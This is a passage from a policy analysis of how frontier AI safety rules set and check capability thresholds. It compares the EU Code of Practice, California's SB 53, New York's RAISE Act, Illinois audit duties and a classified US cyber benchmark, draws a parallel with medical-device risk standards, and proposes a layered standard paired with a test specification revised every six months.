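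Under Measure 4.1, a signatory defines tiers for each risk in terms of what a model can do, and may add other metrics such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Tiers are compulsory for weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

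"Measurable" is close to the verifiability rule in clause 5.5 of the ISO/IEC Directives, but the Code's glossary does not define it. The Code also does not specify a test, score or amount of help, so each signatory decides what to measure. For example, in a template that METR based on a draft of the Code, the developer decides whether a risk is unacceptable by considering evaluation results, threat modelling, the scale and probability of harm, and "appropriate safety margins". An assessor could confirm that a developer had considered all of these, but two assessors might weigh them differently.

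Measure 3.4 lets signatories express a risk estimate as a word, such as "moderate" or "critical", although Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin. A developer can create a margin by lowering a limit expressed as a score by 10 points, but can't do this with a limit expressed as a word.

The rule requiring an unreached tier is easier to check. Astra has already reached Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two levels, for cyber attack, so OpenAI would need a tier above Critical unless it uses different tiers in Europe. The rule keeps developers from running out of thresholds, but they could satisfy it with a tier so extreme that no model will reach it for years.

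Appendix 3 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the tests. Evaluations have to be valid and reproducible, and the elicitation has to match the skill of the attackers in the signatory's own scenarios. Evaluators also need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. METR had half that for Claude Opus 5.5, although it may not have been testing the model under the Code. Independent evaluators have to test the model too, unless the signatory searches early and finds nobody qualified, in which case it has to allow for the extra uncertainty. An official can check how many days the evaluators had, but cannot easily verify that the elicitation matched a hypothetical attacker's skill.

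The Code is more exact on other subjects. For protecting models against theft, it describes an attacker with about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. A cyber threshold needs a reference attacker of this kind, but the Code does not use this one to set a threshold. Signatories also have to encrypt stored model weights to at least 256-bit security and report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

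One clause does depend on test scores, and it lets a signatory skip outside evaluation of a model that counts as "similarly safe" to an accepted reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, and nothing else may suggest a materially greater risk. This is a result clause with a relative limit, so nobody has to set a fixed maximum score. However, the signatory chooses the benchmarks and is usually the one that judged the reference model's risks acceptable. The clause is also of little use for the most capable models, which usually outscore their predecessors.

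Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for that finding, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold. The justification goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose how much risk to accept but must set the criteria in advance, so they cannot adjust the criteria when deciding whether to release a model. This protection is weakened because signatories may update their frameworks, though they must explain each change in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A developer could therefore still raise a tier shortly before a release, but could not hide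 the change from the regulator.

### California and New York

The main duty in SB 53, now section 22757.12 of California's *Business and Professions Code*, is that a large developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Anyone can check on the developer's website that it has written and published one. It is harder to check that the developer implements and complies with the framework, because an assessor needs internal records and a framework that makes definite commitments.

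The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. One is defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, a term the statute defines using the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The section does not require the thresholds to be measurable. A developer could arguably satisfy it by promising stronger safeguards when a model gives "significant help" with a weapon.

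A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore relax a threshold and release a model before the public learns of the change.

The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer incorrectly announces that its model is below a threshold. If the threshold is a test score, the state's Attorney General, who enforces the law, can compare the announcement with the test records. If the threshold is "significant help", the developer can probably show that it had reasons for its view.

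New York's RAISE Act will take a similar approach from January 2027. The state's attorney general and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will enforce it. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

### Audits in Illinois from 2028

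Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The auditor must also have technical expertise. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor's payment may not depend on the result and that the developer must provide access to reasonably necessary materials.

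The act requires the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. They cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and document a judgement, but not how many attempts a cyber test needs or how to elicit a model's abilities. Auditors will need another source for those details, which could be a technical standard.

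Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Crowell & Moring writes that auditors will examine model risks and mitigations. In Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to compliance with the act's framework requirements. If the last two, narrower descriptions are right, an auditor who thinks a threshold is far too high may have nothing to report if the developer followed it. "Substantially" also leaves open how large a lapse must be before the auditor reports a failure.

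An annual audit may also come late. If a developer releases a model just after one audit, the next could be almost a year away, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

### A classified federal threshold

In one American scheme, the government sets the capability threshold itself. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 tells national security officials to build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. Models that meet a classified threshold become "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

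This is close to a result clause, but it is voluntary, and there is no public definition of a covered model. The rules on nuclear power plants at least describe the expected attackers in general terms. The director of the National Security Agency also sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside body can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the process, while government agencies keep the final decision.

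| Text | Verb | Object | What it binds | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 4.1 | Will define | Measurable tiers for each risk | Process | Framework | AI Office |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Will ensure | Rigorous tests with state-of-the-art elicitation | Test procedure, without a named test | Results, with at least five random samples per test | Outside evaluators, AI Office |
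| EU Code, Appendix 2.2 | May consider | A model "similarly safe" if it scores no higher than a reference model | Result, for an exemption | Benchmark scores | AI Office |
| EU Code, Measure 7.2 | Will provide | A justification that the risks are acceptable | Argument | Report on the model | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Shall write, implement, comply with and publish | A framework that describes the approach to thresholds | Process | Framework, reports on each release | Attorney General |
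| New York, RAISE Act | Shall describe | The developer's approach to catastrophic risk | Process | Framework | Attorney General, state office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Shall retain | An independent auditor | Process | Audit report | Auditor |
| Executive Order 14409 | Asks for | Early access to models above a cyber threshold | Result, with a secret limit | Classified benchmark | National Security Agency |

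### Adherence without adequacy

The European Code and the three state laws take essentially the same approach, in which the developer defines its thresholds, writes them down, discloses at least part of them and follows them. Companies had already promised something similar. According to METR, sixteen agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later.

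Two invented developers show what an auditor can and cannot verify under this approach:

- *Developer A:* We will apply safeguards S if the model completes The Last Ones in any of 59 attempts.
- *Developer B:* We will apply safeguards S if the model substantially increases the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack.

Suppose both developers have the same model, and it completes the range three times. Developer A has to apply the safeguards, and an auditor can confirm this from the test records. Developer B may decide that three completions on an undefended network are not a substantial increase. Its auditor can confirm that the right people met and considered the evidence, but has no objective way to show that they were wrong. Both developers can comply with SB 53, even if only Developer A applies safeguards to the model.

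The auditor can therefore verify adherence only as far as the developer's wording allows. A legal duty to follow the framework may encourage vague wording, because breaches of a precise threshold are much easier to detect, as Anthropic's late evaluation showed. The European requirement that tiers be measurable encourages precise wording, provided that the AI Office rejects unmeasurable ones.

Under the public texts, developers mainly review the adequacy of their own frameworks and safeguards. Signatories of the Code assess at least every 12 months whether their framework is appropriate for their models' risks. In California, a developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before releasing a model. An outsider can establish that a review took place but has no common threshold for judging its conclusion. In Europe, the AI Office can challenge the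 justification it receives, but it has no common threshold to apply either.

### Who sets the limits for a medical device?

ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, is the best-known precedent for a standard that requires organizations to set their own risk criteria and does not supply any. Top management has to define a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the manufacturer has to turn that policy into criteria in the plan for each device.

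Suppose a company makes a pump that delivers drugs into a vein. It decides that a fatal overdose is acceptable only if it happens less than once in ten million infusions (an invented figure). It then estimates the risk, finds it too high, adds an automatic cut-off, checks that the cut-off works and estimates the risk again. An assessor can follow each step in the file, but a careless company could have set a limit of one in ten thousand and kept equally good records.

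Other rules make that difficult. The company's policy has to take account of applicable regulations and relevant international standards, and some of those standards set numerical limits. IEC 60601-1, for example, allows parts connected directly to the heart to leak no more than 10 microamperes of current into the patient in normal use. If a device meets a limit like this, its maker can generally presume that the corresponding risk is acceptable. For riskier devices sold in Europe, an independent body also reviews the maker's documentation before sale, and hospitals report injuries afterwards.

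For medical devices, the maker's own criteria therefore matter mainly where no product standard has set a limit. AI developers have to rely almost entirely on their own criteria, because no standard sets a limit on help with weapons or on autonomous attacks. A committee that copied only ISO 14971 would leave out the limits in product standards, which constrain device makers most.

Medical devices and AI also differ in who bears the risk. A patient who accepts a small risk from a pump usually benefits from the treatment, and ISO 14971 lets a maker weigh such benefits against the remaining risk. Someone killed in an attack planned with an AI model may never have used the model. This is a reason to give people other than the developer a say in the criteria.

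### Projects under way

AI developers can already obtain a certificate for this kind of process under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. The standard requires an organisation to set its own criteria for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable AI risks. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate is evidence that the company manages AI risks in an organised way, but doesn't show that any of its thresholds is in the right place.

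The most relevant new project is INCITS 594202x, *Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. It is run by INCITS, a committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) to develop American information technology standards. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice of 16 June, invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. The project covers the full risk management lifecycle for the most advanced general-purpose systems, and the risks in scope include the creation of advanced cyber or biological threats.

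The notice contains no draft, member list or deadline. The word "framework" and the emphasis on a lifecycle suggest that the standard will contain process clauses, possibly similar to those in SB 53. The project could still add something the state laws lack, such as a definition of "measurable" or a list of what each threshold must specify.

ANSI's rules require a balance of interests on the committee. Traditionally, no group holds more than a third of the seats on a body that writes safety-related standards, or a majority on other bodies. Developers are still likely to be influential because they have most of the relevant test data and staff. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the project in ANSI's notice. He was also due to moderate a session on it at ANSI's summit in July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

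The EU's AI Act allows for harmonised standards on the duties of general-purpose model developers. A developer that met such a standard would be presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, a presumption the Code does not provide. The Commission has to request these standards from the European standards bodies. Its original request on AI, from 2023, concerned high-risk systems, so general-purpose models need a separate one. In the meantime, the Code lets signatories rely on international standards where these cover the same subjects.

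Other work covers testing but does not set thresholds. NIST AI 800-2 and ISO/IEC 42119-8 do not specify most of the important test settings. The UK AI Security Institute's October 2026 plan is for best practice that could later inform standards, so this work is at an even earlier stage.

SB 53 gives all these projects some legal weight because it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national and international standards. If INCITS published a threshold, a large developer would have to address it publicly, though the word "approaches" might let the developer explain that it had decided not to use the threshold.

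### Three institutional positions

Anterola and colleagues argue for a common minimum that outsiders can verify. Participants in a survey by Schuett and colleagues broadly supported the principle. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that government authorities should be able to enforce them, and that a company should disclose publicly when its model exceeds one. But they did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold, or on what else a company should do when its model exceeds it. The survey therefore supports setting thresholds jointly but gives a committee little help in deciding where to set them.

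The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggests tiers based on expected harm, each with specific safeguards. It argues that defining an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. Assessors could easily apply a table that links tiers to safeguards once they agreed on a model's tier, but they are unlikely to agree because estimates of the harm from cybercrime vary so widely.

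Developers prefer capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls them an "effective compromise" because they are closer to the danger than computing power and easier to measure than risk. The Forum treats thresholds as part of each developer's own framework and leaves open how to determine that a model has crossed one. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls the measurement science of AI safety "relatively immature". That is a good reason to be cautious about writing a fixed score into a law, but a weaker reason to let each developer set its own threshold, because developers depend on the same tests.

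The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a third position in November. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which acting early can entrench bad policies and waiting can leave society exposed. They favour the approach behind SB 53, under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They also acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. SB 53 currently relies more on trust than on verification, because it requires disclosure but no independent audit.

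A policy could start with verified claims and move to common thresholds later, if the evidence collected in the first stage is comparable. If one developer reports completions of a cyber range and another reports the opinion of an expert panel, a committee won't be able to set a common limit even after several years of disclosures. SB 53 only encourages developers to match industry best practice in what they disclose. A legislature could instead require every large developer to report results on a few common tests, which would give a future committee comparable data while still letting each developer set its own thresholds.

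### A stable clause and a changing test

A fixed test goes out of date too quickly for a standard, and a process clause lets developers choose their own limits. A layered design tries to avoid both problems by splitting the requirement between two documents:

- *Standard, revised every few years:* Before release, the developer shall test each model under the current edition of specification T. If the result reaches the limit in T, the developer shall apply safeguards S.
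- *Specification T, revised every six months:* the version of the cyber range, the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts, the decision rule and the limit.

This is stricter than the developer-set thresholds in current law, because the developer controls neither document. It is also faster to update than a conventional standard. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, that length grows about 500-fold during a three-year ISO project (2⁹ = 512), but less than threefold during the six months between editions of T, so T would still lag somewhat behind the models.

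US encryption rules already work in a similar way. FIPS 140-3, a federal standard from 2019, sets requirements for cryptographic products. A separate NIST publication lists the approved algorithms, so NIST can remove a weak one without rewriting the standard. Accredited laboratories test the products, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the results, but manufacturers have sometimes waited more than a year for that review. An AI developer that releases several models a year could not work with such a delay, so revising the test quickly would help little unless assessment were also fast.

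AI legislation contains hints of the same idea. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that California's Department of Technology recommends each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, taking into account thresholds in international standards. But the department can only advise the legislature, and the definitions determine who has duties, not which capabilities trigger safeguards. In Europe, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended reviews about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

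The main weakness of the layered design is that power moves to whoever revises T. A committee could restrain the revisers by fixing reference points in the standard:

*Each new edition of T shall give the same verdict as the previous edition on at least nine of the ten reference models in Annex C.*

The reference models would need open weights so that every laboratory could keep unchanged copies. An assessor could check this clause by running both editions on them. The method would work less well as models improve, because testing ten old models that all fall far below a limit does not help locate it. The committee would have to replace some of them regularly, and each time it would again have to judge which side of the limit the new model belongs on.

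Another problem is that a law referring to the standard may not cover new editions automatically. American federal regulations can incorporate only a specific edition of an outside document, and some state courts have held that a legislature may not adopt a private body's future editions in advance. In either case, officials would have to approve each edition of T before it became binding, which could take longer than the six months between editions. A legislature could avoid this by giving a public agency the power to issue T, but the test would then be open to the kind of political interference that stopped CAISI's publications.

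A standard also needs a rule for the change from one edition to the next. If a developer tests a model in May and a stricter edition appears in June, the rule should make clear whether the model can still go on sale in July. The standard could apply the edition in force on the day the test began, and have each result expire after a few months so that nobody can rely on an old one.

T may also simply stop being revised because the body responsible for it loses its funding or cannot agree. Developers would then keep passing an obsolete test and could truthfully claim to conform. An expiry date would prevent this:

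*If the current edition of T is more than 12 months old, the developer shall apply safeguards S to every new model that is more capable, on index I, than the most capable model tested under that edition.*

Developers would then have an interest in keeping the test up to date. Without such a clause, they would benefit from letting it age.
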